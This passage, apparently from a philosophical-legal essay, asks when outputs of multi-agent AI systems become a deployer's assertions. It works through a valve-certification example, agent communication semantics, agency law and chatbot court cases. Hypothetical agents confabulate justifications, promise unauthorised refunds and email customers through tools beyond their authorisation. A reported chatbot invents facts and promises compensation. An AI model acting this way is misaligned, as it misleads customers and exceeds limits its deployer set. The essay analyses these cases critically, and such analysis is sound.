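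A manufacturer that hands its log to an auditor similarly conveys that this is the log she asked for, but it doesn't thereby assert that the pressure test failed, or that it passed. If the manufacturer adds "This log is complete and nobody has altered it", it asserts something about the log. That assertion would be false if someone had deleted A's note, even if every remaining line were true.

What the manufacturer asserts also depends on what the auditor asks. If she asks what the checking agents found and the manufacturer sends their reports, it has given her an attributed report, which is accurate even if A was wrong. If she asks whether the valve passed its pressure test and the manufacturer replies only "See the log", it seems to be offering the log as its answer. But the log contains two passes and a failure, so unless she knows that the majority decides, she can't tell what the manufacturer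 is claiming about the valve, and it may not be claiming anything.

The log comes closest to being part of the system's assertion when the answer relies on it, as in "Yes, valve V is certified for outdoor use (see the test log)." The manufacturer has then claimed, or at least implied, that the log supports the answer. But it hasn't asserted every line of the log, just as a scientist who cites a paper for one measurement doesn't assert everything else in the paper. There is even less reason to treat A's note as asserted, because the manufacturer can hardly be offering it as support for a yes.

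The wording around the link could commit the manufacturer to more. According to the notes in the U.S. Government Publishing Office text, a party can adopt someone else's statement, sometimes without knowing what it contains, as in "X is a reliable person and knows what he is talking about." If the manufacturer had authorised the interface agent to vouch for the log, and the agent wrote "Every finding in our test log is accurate", the manufacturer would be vouching for A's note too. A link to only the entries that record passes would make it much clearer which findings the manufacturer stood behind, but it would also keep A's dissent from the customer.

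## What does an assertion commit the system to?

Once the manufacturer has told a customer that valve V is certified, it owes her certain things. Philosophers describe these debts in different terms, but their lists largely overlap:

- The speaker must give reasons for the claim if someone challenges it. Robert Brandom puts this duty at the centre of his account.
- The speaker must withdraw the claim if it turns out to be wrong or she can't defend it. Marsili treats this as part of the same responsibility as giving reasons.
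- The speaker mustn't contradict the claim while it stands, since she can't defend both "V is certified" and "V is not certified".
- The speaker must act as if the claim were true. Ludwig says that a group commits itself to treating what it asserts as a "fixed point" when it plans.
- The speaker must let the audience rely on the claim. Ludwig compares this to any joint task, in which each person gives the others leave to rely on her doing her part. If she doesn't believe what she said, or acts against it, the audience can call her to account.

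A language model with the right information can do the first three by writing more text, but the last two take more than text. If the manufacturer's own maintenance crew refuses to fit valve V outdoors, the company isn't acting as if its claim were true, however well the interface agent defends it.

### From private beliefs to public commitments

Computer scientists faced a version of this question when they designed languages for software agents from different companies to communicate in. Every message in such a language has a type, such as "inform" or "request", and the designers had to specify what sending each type involves.

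The best-known standard came from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents. FIPA (2002) defines "inform" by what goes on in the two agents. For a sender i, a receiver j and a proposition φ:

- Precondition: B_i φ ∧ ¬B_i(Bif_j φ ∨ Uif_j φ)
- Intended effect: B_j φ

B_i φ means that i believes φ. Bif_j φ means that j has a belief about whether φ is true, and Uif_j φ means that j is uncertain about it. So the sender must believe φ, must not think that the receiver already has a view about φ, and aims to make the receiver believe φ.

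Suppose the customer asks the interface agent to repeat its yes in an email for her files. She already believes that the valve is certified, and the agent has every reason to think she does. Under FIPA's definitions, the agent therefore can't "inform" her again, and it can't "confirm" the claim either, because that act is only for receivers who are uncertain. Yet she would expect to hold the manufacturer to that email more than to any other message.

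A bigger problem is checking whether an agent is sincere. FIPA assumes that senders are, but a company that buys from a stranger's agent can't see what that agent believes. Singh argues in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* that even someone who knew exactly how an agent was built couldn't determine what it believes. Later experiments on models' internal activity may have weakened that point, but a customer can't run them on the manufacturer's system. Singh also objects to defining public communication in terms of private beliefs. For example, a person who raises a hand at an auction has made a bid, whether or not she meant to.

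Singh therefore defines messages by the commitments they create. C(x, y, p) means that x, the debtor, is committed to y, the creditor, that p. Every commitment also belongs to a group G, whose rules apply to it. When x informs y that p, x takes on three commitments:

| Commitment | Formula | In the valve case |
|---|---|---|
| To the hearer, that p is true | C(x, y, p) | Valve V is certified |
| To the hearer, that x believes p | C(x, y, B_x p) | The speaker believes that it is |
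| To the group, that x has reason to know p | C(x, G, inform(x, y, p) ⇝ p) | The speaker says this only when it is true |

The arrow ⇝ means roughly that p holds in every situation similar to one in which x sends the message. The last commitment therefore concerns the speaker's reliability, and one correct answer isn't enough to satisfy it. An orchestrator that approved valves at random would violate this commitment even when it happened to be right.

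Anyone with the test records can check whether the valve is certified. To check the commitment about reliability, Singh suggests appealing to an authority within the group, such as an elected leader. The commitment about belief can't be checked safely when the agents have different makers, so he doesn't use it to test whether they follow the rules. Leaving it out also helps with machines, because an interface agent without beliefs would break that commitment every time it informed anyone of anything. The other two commitments require neither beliefs nor a speaker that sanctions could hurt.

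Singh defines declarations separately, as committing the speaker to having the power to make something so. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025) illustrates the difference with football. When a referee says "foul", it is a foul, but a fan who posts "foul by Smith" can only inform or misinform readers. If the manufacturer let the system certify valves by announcing that they are certified, "Valve V is certified" would be like the referee's call. Under the actual rule, certification depends on the tests, so the sentence is a report and can be false.

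In *Research Directions in Agent Communication* (2013), Chopra, Artikis and colleagues disagreed about a lot, but they agreed that the meaning of messages between independent agents should rest on social concepts and that FIPA's definitions don't suit such settings. Today's agents mostly use neither approach. *G2CP* (2026) observes that agents built on language models typically write to each other in ordinary language. According to *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025), current standards such as A2A fix the format of a message but don't manage its meaning. The valve customer gets a sentence with no "inform" label, so she has to work out from the words and the setting what the manufacturer has committed to.

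### The life of a commitment

Fornara and Colombetti (2002), in *Operational Specification of a Commitment-Based Agent Communication Language*, turn the idea into something a program can store. Each commitment is a record with a debtor, a creditor, a content, an optional condition and a state. The main states are:

- Precommitment: someone has asked for the commitment, but the debtor hasn't accepted it.
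- Conditional: the commitment takes effect only if something else happens first.
- Active: the commitment is in force, and the system has not yet settled whether its content is true.
- Fulfilled or violated: the content has turned out true or false.
- Cancelled: the commitment no longer exists.

In this scheme, for a to inform b that P is to create the record C(active, a, b, P). A question is a request for such a record. When the customer asks whether valve V is certified, she creates a precommitment, which lapses if the system doesn't react within a time limit. When the system says yes, it fulfils her request and creates a new record, C(active, manufacturer, customer, "V is certified on 7 October").

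The valve already either is or isn't certified on that day. The record stays active only until some process establishes which, and then it changes permanently to fulfilled or violated.

In this scheme only the creditor can cancel a commitment that is in force. (A joint commitment is different, because no party can cancel it alone.) This rule makes sense for deliveries, since the customer may no longer want the goods. It fits claims of fact less well. If the customer says "Never mind, I'll ask the laboratory", the manufacturer no longer has to explain itself to her, but it still told her something false if the valve wasn't certified. People also normally retract their own claims without asking the listener's permission.

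The scheme works better with two records for each assertion, one for the truth of the claim and one for the duty to defend it. These correspond to the two parts of commitment in Marsili's definition. The speaker can close the record of the duty by retracting, but nobody can close the record of truth, because a retraction doesn't change what was true on 7 October.

The main objection to this approach is that commitment alone doesn't capture what is special about informing someone. Fornara and Colombetti admit that their definitions of "inform" and "promise" coincide when the content is a future act. If the interface agent writes "We will ship your valve on Friday", the record is the same whether this is a forecast or a promise. If the valve doesn't ship, the customer can expect a correction in either case, but she can also expect the valve if it was a promise. Peter Pagin gives a related counterexample,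 in which a speaker commits herself to a proposition without presenting it as true. In Chopra and colleagues, Andrew Jones and Alexander Artikis also doubt that commitment is enough by itself, though they accept a social approach. The remedy for the valve answer is to keep the records and add Marsili's requirement that the speaker present the content as true.

### A ledger for "yes"

The table follows the valve answer through a week, on the assumption that the manufacturer is the principal and authorised the system to answer.

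| Event | Claim that V is certified | Duty to defend it | What the customer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| She asks about valve V | No record yet | None | Wait for a reply or drop the question |
| The system says yes | Active | Reasons available on request | Rely on the answer and pass it on |
| She asks, "How do you know?" | Active | Reasons or a withdrawal now due | Judge the reasons for herself |
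| The manufacturer retracts because V had failed the frost test | Violated | Closed | Complain that she was misled, but no longer rely on the answer |
| With no retraction, a new instance answers next week | Still active | Still owed, whichever instance she asks | Hold the manufacturer to last week's yes |

The interface agent has difficulty meeting the challenge because it received only a finished sentence. It needs access to the log, or to an agent that has read it. Without either, a language model may produce a plausible explanation, such as "All three checks agreed." This explanation is a second assertion, and it is false if the checks were split, even if the valve is certified. The agent would do better to write, "I can't see the test records, but I've asked someone who can." This postpones the justification without adding a false claim. Once the customer has seen the test records and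 the rule, the manufacturer has met its obligation, and she has no right to new reasons each time she repeats her question.

A manufacturer can retract a claim without conceding that it was false. If it says "We were wrong, V failed the frost test," it admits the error. But "We can no longer support what we told you" leaves open whether the original claim was false, because the manufacturer may have lost the records of a valve that passed. With either message, the manufacturer no longer has a duty to defend the yes, but it accepts that the yes was its claim, which it would not do in a disavowal.

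The ledger records no compensation for a cracked pipe. Singh handles compensation with metacommitments, which are commitments about other commitments. One might require anyone who breaks a certain kind of commitment to do something else instead. A manufacturer could publish one: "If our assistant gives you a wrong certification, we will replace the valve." Without it, the customer's contract and the law determine what she can recover, and the assertion itself gives her only the standing to complain and demand a correction.

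The ledger also simplifies the exchange it describes. Chopra and colleagues warn that agents communicating over a network share no single up-to-date record. Messages cross, each party updates its own copy, and a customer may conclude that a merchant owes her a delivery while the merchant concludes that it doesn't. Suppose the manufacturer sends its retraction at 9:59, the customer orders ten valves at 10:00, and the retraction reaches her at 10:01. The manufacturer's copy shows that she ordered after the retraction, while hers shows that she ordered before it. Since the yes was meant to let her rely on it, whether she was entitled to order should depend on her copy. A speaker can stop defending a claim at any time, but the listener is still entitled to rely on it until she has had a chance to hear the retraction.

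### When the agents are gone

In Fornara and Colombetti, the debtor is a name in a register, and the record doesn't depend on any agent's internal state. If the register names the manufacturer, the commitment remains after the interface agent that wrote "yes" stops running, just as a shop still owes its debts after the clerk who ran them up has left. If it named the agent, the customer could be left with a claim against nobody, because the agent may have stopped running a minute after it answered.

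The formal scheme would also allow the team of agents to be the debtor. Singh lets a group count as an agent and make commitments to others. But when the task ends and the team dissolves, someone has to take over its commitments. Fornara and Colombetti mention that a commitment could pass to another debtor but don't work out how. In the valve system, the obvious successor is still the manufacturer.

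Shared memory helps an instance keep a commitment but doesn't make the commitment binding. A competitor's agent with a stolen copy of the log could explain every step behind the valve answer but would owe the customer nothing. A new instance with an empty memory speaks for a company that still owes her an explanation, but it can't provide one, and it might say no without any sign that an earlier instance said yes.

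The records must contain enough to support whatever a later reader will have to defend. *From Conversations to Commitments* (2026), a design study of shared records for agents that deal with businesses, points out that a successful compliance check doesn't by itself establish which version of an offer someone checked. Every task can succeed while the commercial commitment remains unsupported. If the manufacturer changed the supplier of valve V's seals in March, a log entry that reads "V passed the frost test" doesn't establish whether the valve now on sale has passed. A usable record would include the customer's question, the exact answer, the date, the versions of the certification rule and the valve, and the test results behind the answer.

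Whether two answers contradict each other also depends on the dates they cover. Fornara and Colombetti attach a time period to the content of every commitment. If the certificate expires on 10 October, a yes on the 7th and a no on the 14th are both true, and the new instance has nothing to retract. The manufacturer also didn't promise on the 7th to tell the customer about later changes. It may have a duty to do so as the seller of a safety part, but that duty doesn't come from the assertion.

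If the interface agent had added, "I'll email you if the certificate lapses," the commitment would come from the system's own words. An agent that stops running when the chat ends can't send that email unless it has set something up beforehand. *Empty Commitments* (2026), a benchmark for such promises, checks whether the agent made a tool call that could let it keep the promise, but not whether the details of the call match the promise. An agent that scheduled an alert for the wrong valve, W, would therefore pass, even though its promise would be as empty for the customer as one with no alert.

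Only the deployer can fulfill some of the commitments that an assertion creates. The agents can give reasons, retract and avoid contradicting earlier answers if they have the records. They can't recall a batch of valves or make the maintenance crew treat V as fit for outdoor use. An engineer could give the interface agent a tool for issuing refunds, but the money would be the manufacturer's. If the manufacturer shuts the system down and goes back to a telephone line, a customer who asks, "How do you know?" is still entitled to an answer from whoever answers the phone.

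### Exact words, gist and implication

An interface agent usually chooses its own words. If Ludwig's view of human spokespersons applies to such an agent, the manufacturer asserts only the gist of what it says. Ludwig compares a spokesperson who has this freedom to a ghostwriter, and notes that the freedom distances the principal somewhat from what the spokesperson says.

One test of whether two sentences have the same gist is whether the same facts would make both true and the same evidence would defend both. "Valve V is approved for outdoor use under our rules" passes as a restatement of the original "yes". "Valve V is safe outdoors" fails, because a certified valve might be unsafe at −25 °C. An agent that substituted this sentence would give the manufacturer a new claim to defend. The test also protects the customer, because the manufacturer can't deny the commitment by pointing out that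 its assistant wrote "approved" rather than "certified".

The system is committed to the exact wording of an assertion when the principal supplied that wording, as with a prepared statement, or when a small change would alter the facts. For example, changing a part number, a temperature limit or the name of a certifying body would change what the system asserted.

On Brandom's view, the hearer may also claim whatever follows from what she was told. Under the manufacturer's original rule, a certified valve must have passed the frost test, so the customer can tell her insurer, on the manufacturer's word, that the valve passed. The manufacturer never said so, but it can't deny this without taking back its "yes". This holds even for consequences that nobody had noticed. If an engineer proves after a week's work that no valve of this design could have passed, the manufacturer has to withdraw the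 certification or find the mistake in the proof, though it isn't to blame for having missed the conflict earlier.

Mere suggestions aren't assertions on Marsili's account, but claims that the customer's own message takes for granted are harder to classify. Suppose she writes, "Since valve V passed at −25 °C, can I mount it on the north wall?" and the interface agent replies, "Yes, you can mount it on the north wall." Singh suggests that the unstated claims behind a message become consensus if nobody challenges them, and that everyone in the conversation is then committed to them. That seems too strong here, because any customer could commit the manufacturer to a false test result by assuming it in a question. But the agent's reply clearly relies on her premise, and she could reasonably expect a correction if it was wrong. If the valve did not pass, the manufacturer therefore owes her an apology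 for not correcting her, though it has not asserted that the valve passed at −25 °C. It would have asserted this if the agent had written, "Yes, since it passed at −25 °C".

### How sure the system says it is

A hedge changes what the speaker has to defend. If the interface agent writes "Valve V is probably certified", the customer can't complain merely because the valve turns out to be uncertified. She can still ask why certification was probable, and complain if the system had no good reason to say so.

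An assertion that states a numerical confidence commits the system to more than one that doesn't. "I'm 95% sure that valve V is certified" can be a bad claim even if the valve is certified. For example, if the three-condition system says yes on split votes, the probability that it is right may be only about 51%. But one wrong answer doesn't refute a claim to be 95% sure. Over many such answers, about 95 in 100 should be correct, and an auditor with the log and the test records could check whether they are.

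The customer will take the number as the system's confidence in the whole result, but the writing agent can't judge that well because it received only "Both conditions met". The answer "Yes, valve V is certified for outdoor use" plainly follows from that message, so a model could be almost certain of the answer even if the reports behind it conflicted.

*UMAS* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference this makes by comparing uncertainty estimates based on only the final output with estimates based on every agent's output in the run. The estimates came from the probability that a model assigns to the text it produces, not from asking the model how sure it was. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that the method rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as less certain than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing scores 50%. Across five sets of problems and two ways of organising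 the agents, the final output alone scored about 62%. Averaging over the whole run raised this to 70% with Llama 4 Scout and 71% with GPT-4o mini.

A further step, which weighs what the agents read from each other, brought both to between 74% and 75%. Each agent's confidence c is the logarithm of its text's probability, so it is negative, and values closer to zero mean more confidence. When an agent revises its answer after reading the others, the method updates its running score:

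c_new = (1 − w) · c_old + w · c_revised

The weight w grows with the confidence of the other agents whose answers an agent has read. Suppose an agent has a running score of −10 and its revised answer scores −4. If it had read one agent with a score of −5, w is about 0.62 and its new score is about −6.3. If that other agent's score was −20, w is about 0.27 and the new score is only about −8.4. The method therefore discounts a sudden gain in confidence that comes from reading an unsure agent. It does not protect against an agent that is confident and wrong, and Li and colleagues describe the signal as a heuristic, not a truth detector.

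However, on programming problems with Llama 4 Scout, the full method did slightly worse than the final output alone in one of the two arrangements. Both models are well behind current ones. The agents in these tests also read and revised each other's answers, which the valve system's checking agents never do. Averaging over the whole run doesn't depend on such exchanges, so that part of the method could still carry over to the valve system.

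Even a good score of this kind only ranks answers from more to less certain. It doesn't show that a given answer has a 95% chance of being right, so a manufacturer couldn't defend printing it as a percentage. Until someone has compared the scores with actual test results, the interface agent can give the customer more reliable information by telling her how the checks came out.

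## What if the speaker goes beyond its authority, or two outputs conflict?

The manufacturer owes the customer reasons and corrections only for statements that are its own. Three variants of the valve case make it harder to tell which ones are:

- The interface agent has authority to answer questions about certification but not to offer refunds. A customer complains that valve V cracked in the frost, and the agent replies, "We will refund the price of your valve."
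- A checking agent that judged the frost condition "not met" has an email tool for contacting laboratories. It uses the tool to write to the customer, "Valve V failed its frost test." The manufacturer authorised this agent only to report to the orchestrator.
- Two interface agents, one on the manufacturer's website and one in its phone app, receive the same question in the same minute. One answers that valve V is certified for outdoor use, and the other answers that it isn't.

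"We will refund the price" is a promise, not an assertion, but it needs authority just as an assertion does. The agent could also have written "Our policy entitles you to a refund," which is an assertion about the policy and could be false.

### Disavowal and silence

Ludwig holds that a principal can disavow whatever a spokesperson says beyond her authority. How much this covers depends on how free she was to choose her words. If she had a fixed message to deliver, the principal can disavow anything she added. If she was free to explain the principal's views in her own way, the principal can disavow any statement that clearly contradicts her instructions and any detail more specific than the principal meant to convey. For example, in April 2017 Donald Trump's press secretary Sean Spicer claimed that Hitler had not sunk to using chemical weapons, and people did not take the administration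 to be committed to that claim.

Under these rules, the manufacturer can disavow the refund if it told the agent not to offer refunds. If the agent had instead written, "Yes, valve V is certified for outdoor use, and it will outlast your house," the manufacturer could disavow the claim about the house but not the one about certification.

Real instructions may be much vaguer. An agent that has to "resolve complaints fairly" might or might not have authority to refund the price of a valve, and Ludwig thinks such cases have no clear answer. He adds that principals benefit from the vagueness because they can edit the record afterwards to suit themselves. When a television interviewer asked another Trump spokesperson, Sarah Huckabee Sanders, whether Trump disbelieved Obama's denial about the surveillance, she cast doubt on Obama's credibility but then said that she "could not speak for the president"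 on the question. Viewers could take her doubts as the administration's view, and the administration could later deny that they were. A manufacturer could likewise disown its agent's promise of a refund if the agent then added, "I'm only an assistant and can't speak for the company."

A principal can also endorse a statement that it could have disavowed. It then stands behind the statement as if it had intended it, even though it didn't at the time. Ludwig suggests that in many contexts silence amounts to endorsement, provided that the principal is clearly aware of the statement and has had a chance to disavow it. If a manager at the manufacturer reads the refund offer and says nothing while the customer returns her valve, the manufacturer has probably endorsed the offer. The manufacturer hasn't endorsed it if the offer is only recorded in a log that nobody reads.

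Suppose the manufacturer uses a monitoring agent to catch unauthorised promises, and the agent flags the refund offer, but no employee looks at the flag. If the manufacturer gave the agent the power to correct such messages, it seems fairer to treat the flag as the manufacturer's opportunity to disavow the offer than to say, as Ludwig could, that nobody at the manufacturer was aware of it. If that lack of awareness were enough to rule out endorsement, a company could avoid ever endorsing anything by automating its supervision.

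### What the customer may reasonably believe

Ludwig's rules for disavowal depend on what the principal told the spokesperson. The customer usually can't see those instructions, but the law protects people in her position through a separate doctrine, apparent authority.

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out the main rules of American agency law, which concerns people who act for others. An agent has actual authority to do something if the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated to the agent, that the principal wants the agent to do it. Someone has apparent authority if a third party reasonably believes that this person has authority to act for the principal, and the belief is traceable to the principal's own words or conduct. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2024) distinguishes the two by whose reasonable belief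 counts, the agent's or the third party's.

These rules concern human beings and organisations, since the Restatement defines an agent as a person. Software fits the definition of actual authority especially badly if it has no beliefs. But the test for apparent authority can apply to software by analogy, because it depends only on the customer's belief and the principal's conduct.

If the manufacturer put the interface agent behind a button marked "Complaints and refunds", a customer could reasonably believe that the agent had authority to refund the price of a valve, but not to give her a million dollars. A notice in the chat window that only employees can approve refunds would make it unreasonable to believe that the agent could approve even a small one. The more common notice "AI can make mistakes" would have less effect, because it warns her that an answer may be wrong without telling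 her that the answer isn't the manufacturer's. People also sometimes admit that they may be wrong about what they assert.

The checking agent's email shows why the customer's belief must be traceable to the principal. The Ninth Circuit's *4.6 Apparent Agency*, a model instruction for US federal juries, states that apparent agency can never arise solely from the alleged agent's acts. So the checking agent can't give itself apparent authority by signing the email "on behalf of the manufacturer". If the manufacturer gave the agent a company email address and a template with the company's logo, the customer's belief is also traceable to the manufacturer's conduct.

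The Restatement also covers cases in which the principal never represented anyone as its agent. The principal may still be liable if it carelessly caused a third party to believe that a transaction was on its account, or knew of the belief and didn't take reasonable steps to correct it. The third party must also have changed her position to her detriment because of the belief. An email that only reports a test result doesn't fit this rule well, but one in which the checking agent sold the customer a replacement valve could. The provision on known beliefs resembles Ludwig's condition on silence, except that it also requires the customer to have relied on the belief to her detriment.

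The checking agent's low position in the system doesn't by itself disqualify it. In law, an agent can appoint a "subagent" to do part of the agent's job, and the subagent also acts for the original principal. But the agent needs actual or apparent authority to make the appointment. One could similarly ask whether the manufacturer allowed the orchestrator to create agents that can contact customers, or only agents that check records.

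Lackey's account gives the customer's belief no such role, just as it gave the town's attitude none in the case of the police spokeswoman Jane. Actual authority in law doesn't depend on the audience's beliefs either. Lackey's account and the Restatement differ over speakers who lack actual authority but reasonably appear to have it. Lackey would call the refund offer the act of a rogue spokesperson, so it would not be the manufacturer's, however reasonable the customer's belief. Under the Restatement, the offer may bind the manufacturer.

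Treating apparent authority as one more way to acquire the authority that Lackey requires might reconcile them, since her list is open-ended, but apparent authority depends on who is listening. Suppose the interface agent sends the same refund offer to two customers, and an employee has already told one of them that the agent can't approve refunds. Only the other customer can rely on apparent authority, so on this view the same message would be the manufacturer's statement when one customer read it but not when the other did. Lackey objects to this kind of dependence in Jane's case. It seems better to treat apparent authority as a rule about which statements a company must honour, whether or not it made them.

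Apparent authority can also outlast actual authority. If the manufacturer withdraws the phone app's authority to answer certification questions but leaves the app running, customers can reasonably keep believing that it speaks for the company until they have reason to stop.

### Two answers at once

Lackey imagines a nation that has always treated its king as its spokesperson, although nobody realises that its laws give that authority to the queen. Both have authority, the king because nobody has objected and the queen by law. Lackey calls this a conflict of authority, and the king and queen would have to resolve it, perhaps by negotiation, before anyone could determine who has the final say.

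Lackey thinks the same can happen to an individual. Suppose a woman and her husband each hire a lawyer to represent her in a lawsuit, neither knowing that the other has done so. One lawyer says on her behalf that she wants to settle, and the other says that she doesn't. Lackey says that no one can determine what the woman has asserted until someone resolves which lawyer speaks for her.

The two interface agents are in a different position because the manufacturer deliberately deployed both and gave them the same authority, so nobody needs to find out which one speaks for the company. Each answer appears to meet Lackey's conditions, so the manufacturer has asserted both that valve V is certified and that it isn't. This is possible because people also contradict themselves. The woman in the lawsuit can also make two incompatible claims about what she wants, though the contradiction seems less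 tolerable there because she can't both accept and refuse a settlement.

Lackey's verdict fits better if the manufacturer never decided which system was official. For example, the sales department might have launched the website's agent and the engineers the app's agent, each believing that it alone had the right to answer certification questions. What the manufacturer had asserted would then be undecided until someone with authority over both departments settled it. If the manufacturer had already told the app's agent never to contradict the website, Marsili could say that the app's agent had no authority to give its answer.

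When both agents stay within their authority, the manufacturer has to retract one of the conflicting answers; it can't disavow the one it dislikes. Until it does, on Ludwig's account, it can't be sincere about both, because its employees can't plan on the assumption that valve V is certified and also that it isn't.

### The airline and its chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 decision by the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, concerned conflicting outputs. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt went to book a flight on the airline's website after a death in the family. Hong and Foster recount in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149 (CanLII)* that a chatbot advised that customers could still apply for a reduced bereavement fare after flying, within 90 days, but linked to a bereavement travel page that contradicted this advice. Moffatt paid the full fare and applied for a partial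 refund, which the airline refused. According to Business Law Today, Air Canada admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link.

Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a lawyer's commentary, quotes the tribunal's reasoning. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said this in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that it made no difference whether information came from a chatbot or a static page. It found negligent misrepresentation, or carelessly giving someone false or misleading information that they reasonably rely on and are harmed by. Mondaq's *Airline ordered to compensate a BC man* puts the damages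 at $650.88, essentially the difference between the two fares.

The ruling suggests that a company can't avoid responsibility for one of its outputs by pointing to a more accurate one. The tribunal saw no reason to treat the web page as more trustworthy than the chatbot, or to expect customers to check one part of a website against another. So a valve customer who reads "yes" on the manufacturer's website doesn't also have to open the app. This reasoning helps her less if she has seen both answers, because she has a reason to ask which one is right before she relies on either.

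Treating a chatbot as part of a website also removes the question of authority. Under agency law, if the interface agent writes, "I have authority to approve refunds," that statement alone doesn't prove it has the authority. If the agent is part of the manufacturer's website, the same sentence is the manufacturer's own description of its refund process. But unlike with a static page, a persistent visitor may be able to talk a language model into promising a million dollars. Apparent authority handles that case better, because it requires the customer's belief in the agent's authority to be reasonable.

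*Moffatt* is limited in other ways. A later update to Sookman's commentary includes a report that the chatbot hadn't been built with AI, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how it worked. The tribunal awarded damages for inaccurate information about a policy rather than enforcing a promise, so the decision applies more directly to "Our policy entitles you to a refund" than to "We will refund the price."

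### The person with the final say

The US Supreme Court considered who makes a statement in *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), available on FindLaw. An investment fund had issued prospectuses suggesting that it would curb market timing, a kind of short-term trading that harms a fund's other investors. Investors claimed that this was misleading and sued the fund's adviser, which had been closely involved in preparing the prospectuses. All the fund's officers were also officers of the adviser, but the fund was a separate legal entity with its own board of trustees.

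The Court ruled by five votes to four that only the fund had made the statements. A statement's maker is whoever has ultimate authority over it, including its content and whether and how to communicate it. Anyone without that control can only suggest what to say. The majority compared the adviser to a speechwriter. It added that attributing a statement to someone is ordinarily strong evidence that only that person made it. Langevoort points out in *Lies Without Liars?* that under this rule the adviser would not have made a misrepresentation even if it had caused the lie to appear.

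Justice Breyer's dissent argued that several people can make the same statement. Employees make statements that their superiors could have changed. A president can make a statement through a press officer, even one the press officer issues in her own name. Breyer's account seems closer to ordinary English than the majority's rule, and it fits Ludwig's view that a spokesperson and her principal each do something when she speaks.

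Under the majority's rule, the manufacturer made both of the conflicting valve answers, because neither interface agent has the final say over what the company tells its customers. The same would be true if the manufacturer rented the system from an AI company, as long as the manufacturer still controlled what the system could send. The AI company would then be in the adviser's position.

The refund offer and the email are harder to classify. The manufacturer had the right to stop both, but nobody there decided to send either one. *Janus* doesn't settle whether an unused right to control a message is enough, because the fund in that case had filed the prospectuses itself. The Court was also interpreting the word "make" in one securities rule, Rule 10b-5, and it read the word narrowly because it didn't want to expand private lawsuits. Neither opinion was meant to define assertion.

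### Courts and AI statements in 2025 and 2026

More recent rulings deal directly with AI systems, and their outcomes differ. In Germany, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against a medical practice whose website chatbot had credited its managing directors with specialist titles that didn't exist. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that the court rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party. According to the law firm CMS, the practice would have been responsible even if it had programmed the chatbot only with correct information. The court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice because the attribution questions were new.

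The reasoning in the Hamm case is stricter than Ludwig's rules. If the manufacturer gives the interface agent accurate records and tells it to follow them, Ludwig would let the manufacturer disavow an answer that contradicts the records. Under the Hamm reasoning, the accurate records would not help the manufacturer.

Two other German courts have issued preliminary orders about statements that AI systems made to the public:

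- In September 2025, the Hamburg Regional Court prohibited the AI company xAI from spreading a false claim that its chatbot Grok had posted on the social network X. As Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI* explains, the post claimed that the campaign group Campact received government funding. The order, which Hochschule Darmstadt's *LG Hamburg Unterlassungsanspruch* reproduces, includes the sources that Grok listed at the end of its post, among them a German news programme.
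- In May 2026, Munich Regional Court I granted an interim injunction against Google over false statements in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, as Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit concerning false AI-generated statements in AI Overviews* records. TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* explains that the court held Google directly responsible for the text although an algorithm had generated and displayed it.

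A Chinese case from January 2026 is the closest to the refund variant. According to the news site Sixth Tone, a man surnamed Liang asked an AI system about a university, and it invented a campus. When he produced evidence to the contrary, the system promised to compensate him if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued and lost. Gowling WLG's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case* gives the promised sum as 100,000 yuan and reports the court's view that such promises don't express the provider's intent, and that an AI system isn't a legal subject and can't act as an agent or representative.

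Apparent authority would probably have led to the same result on narrower grounds, since hardly anyone could reasonably believe that a general information service had authorized its chatbot to pay out 100,000 yuan during an argument. The valve customer has a better case because she is asking the company that sold her the valve for a refund. The Hangzhou court's broader reason seems to count against her too, but even if software can't represent anyone, a company might still bind itself by using software as a tool. Sookman cites a 1972 case in which a US court held the insurer State Farm to a policy renewal that its computer had issued. That computer was applying instructions from the company's programmers, though, whereas the interface agent offered a refund that its instructions didn't allow.

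### Responsibility without assertion

The table shows what each test implies for the three variants, assuming no employee had seen the messages. The rows for the two court cases extend the courts' reasoning to situations neither court considered.

| Test | Refund offer | Checking agent's email | Opposite answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ludwig | The manufacturer can disavow it | The manufacturer can disavow it | The manufacturer asserts the one that follows from its rule and records, or both if it lets the agents settle such questions |
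| Lackey | Not the manufacturer's | Not the manufacturer's | Both are the manufacturer's, unless it is undecided who has the final say |
| Actual authority | Doesn't bind the manufacturer | Doesn't bind the manufacturer | The manufacturer authorised both agents |
| Apparent authority | Binds it if customers could reasonably think the agent handled refunds | Binds it if its own conduct made the agent look authorised | Both agents have it, but the customer can't reasonably rely on either answer once she has seen both |
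| *Moffatt* | A false description of the refund policy is the manufacturer's; a bare promise is less clear | Unclear, since an email isn't part of a website | Both are the manufacturer's |
| *Janus* | The manufacturer's, if an unused right to control it is enough | The manufacturer's, on the same condition | The manufacturer made both |

When a court holds a company responsible for an output, it usually hasn't decided that anyone asserted anything. The German orders against xAI and Google concern spreading false claims, and people can spread a claim without asserting it, as a newspaper does when it prints a reader's letter. The Hamm court ruled that the chatbot's answers were unfair commercial practices, which need not be assertions. The Restatement makes a careless principal liable for a transaction it never authorised to protect people who relied on an appearance, even though the principal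 may have said nothing.

*Moffatt* comes closer, because misrepresentation requires the airline to have represented something to its customer. But a representation can be merely misleading, and on Marsili's account a company can mislead people about something without asserting it. In any case, the representation was Air Canada's. The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of a website, so its ruling supports the view that a deployer speaks through its system, but not the view that the system is itself a speaker.

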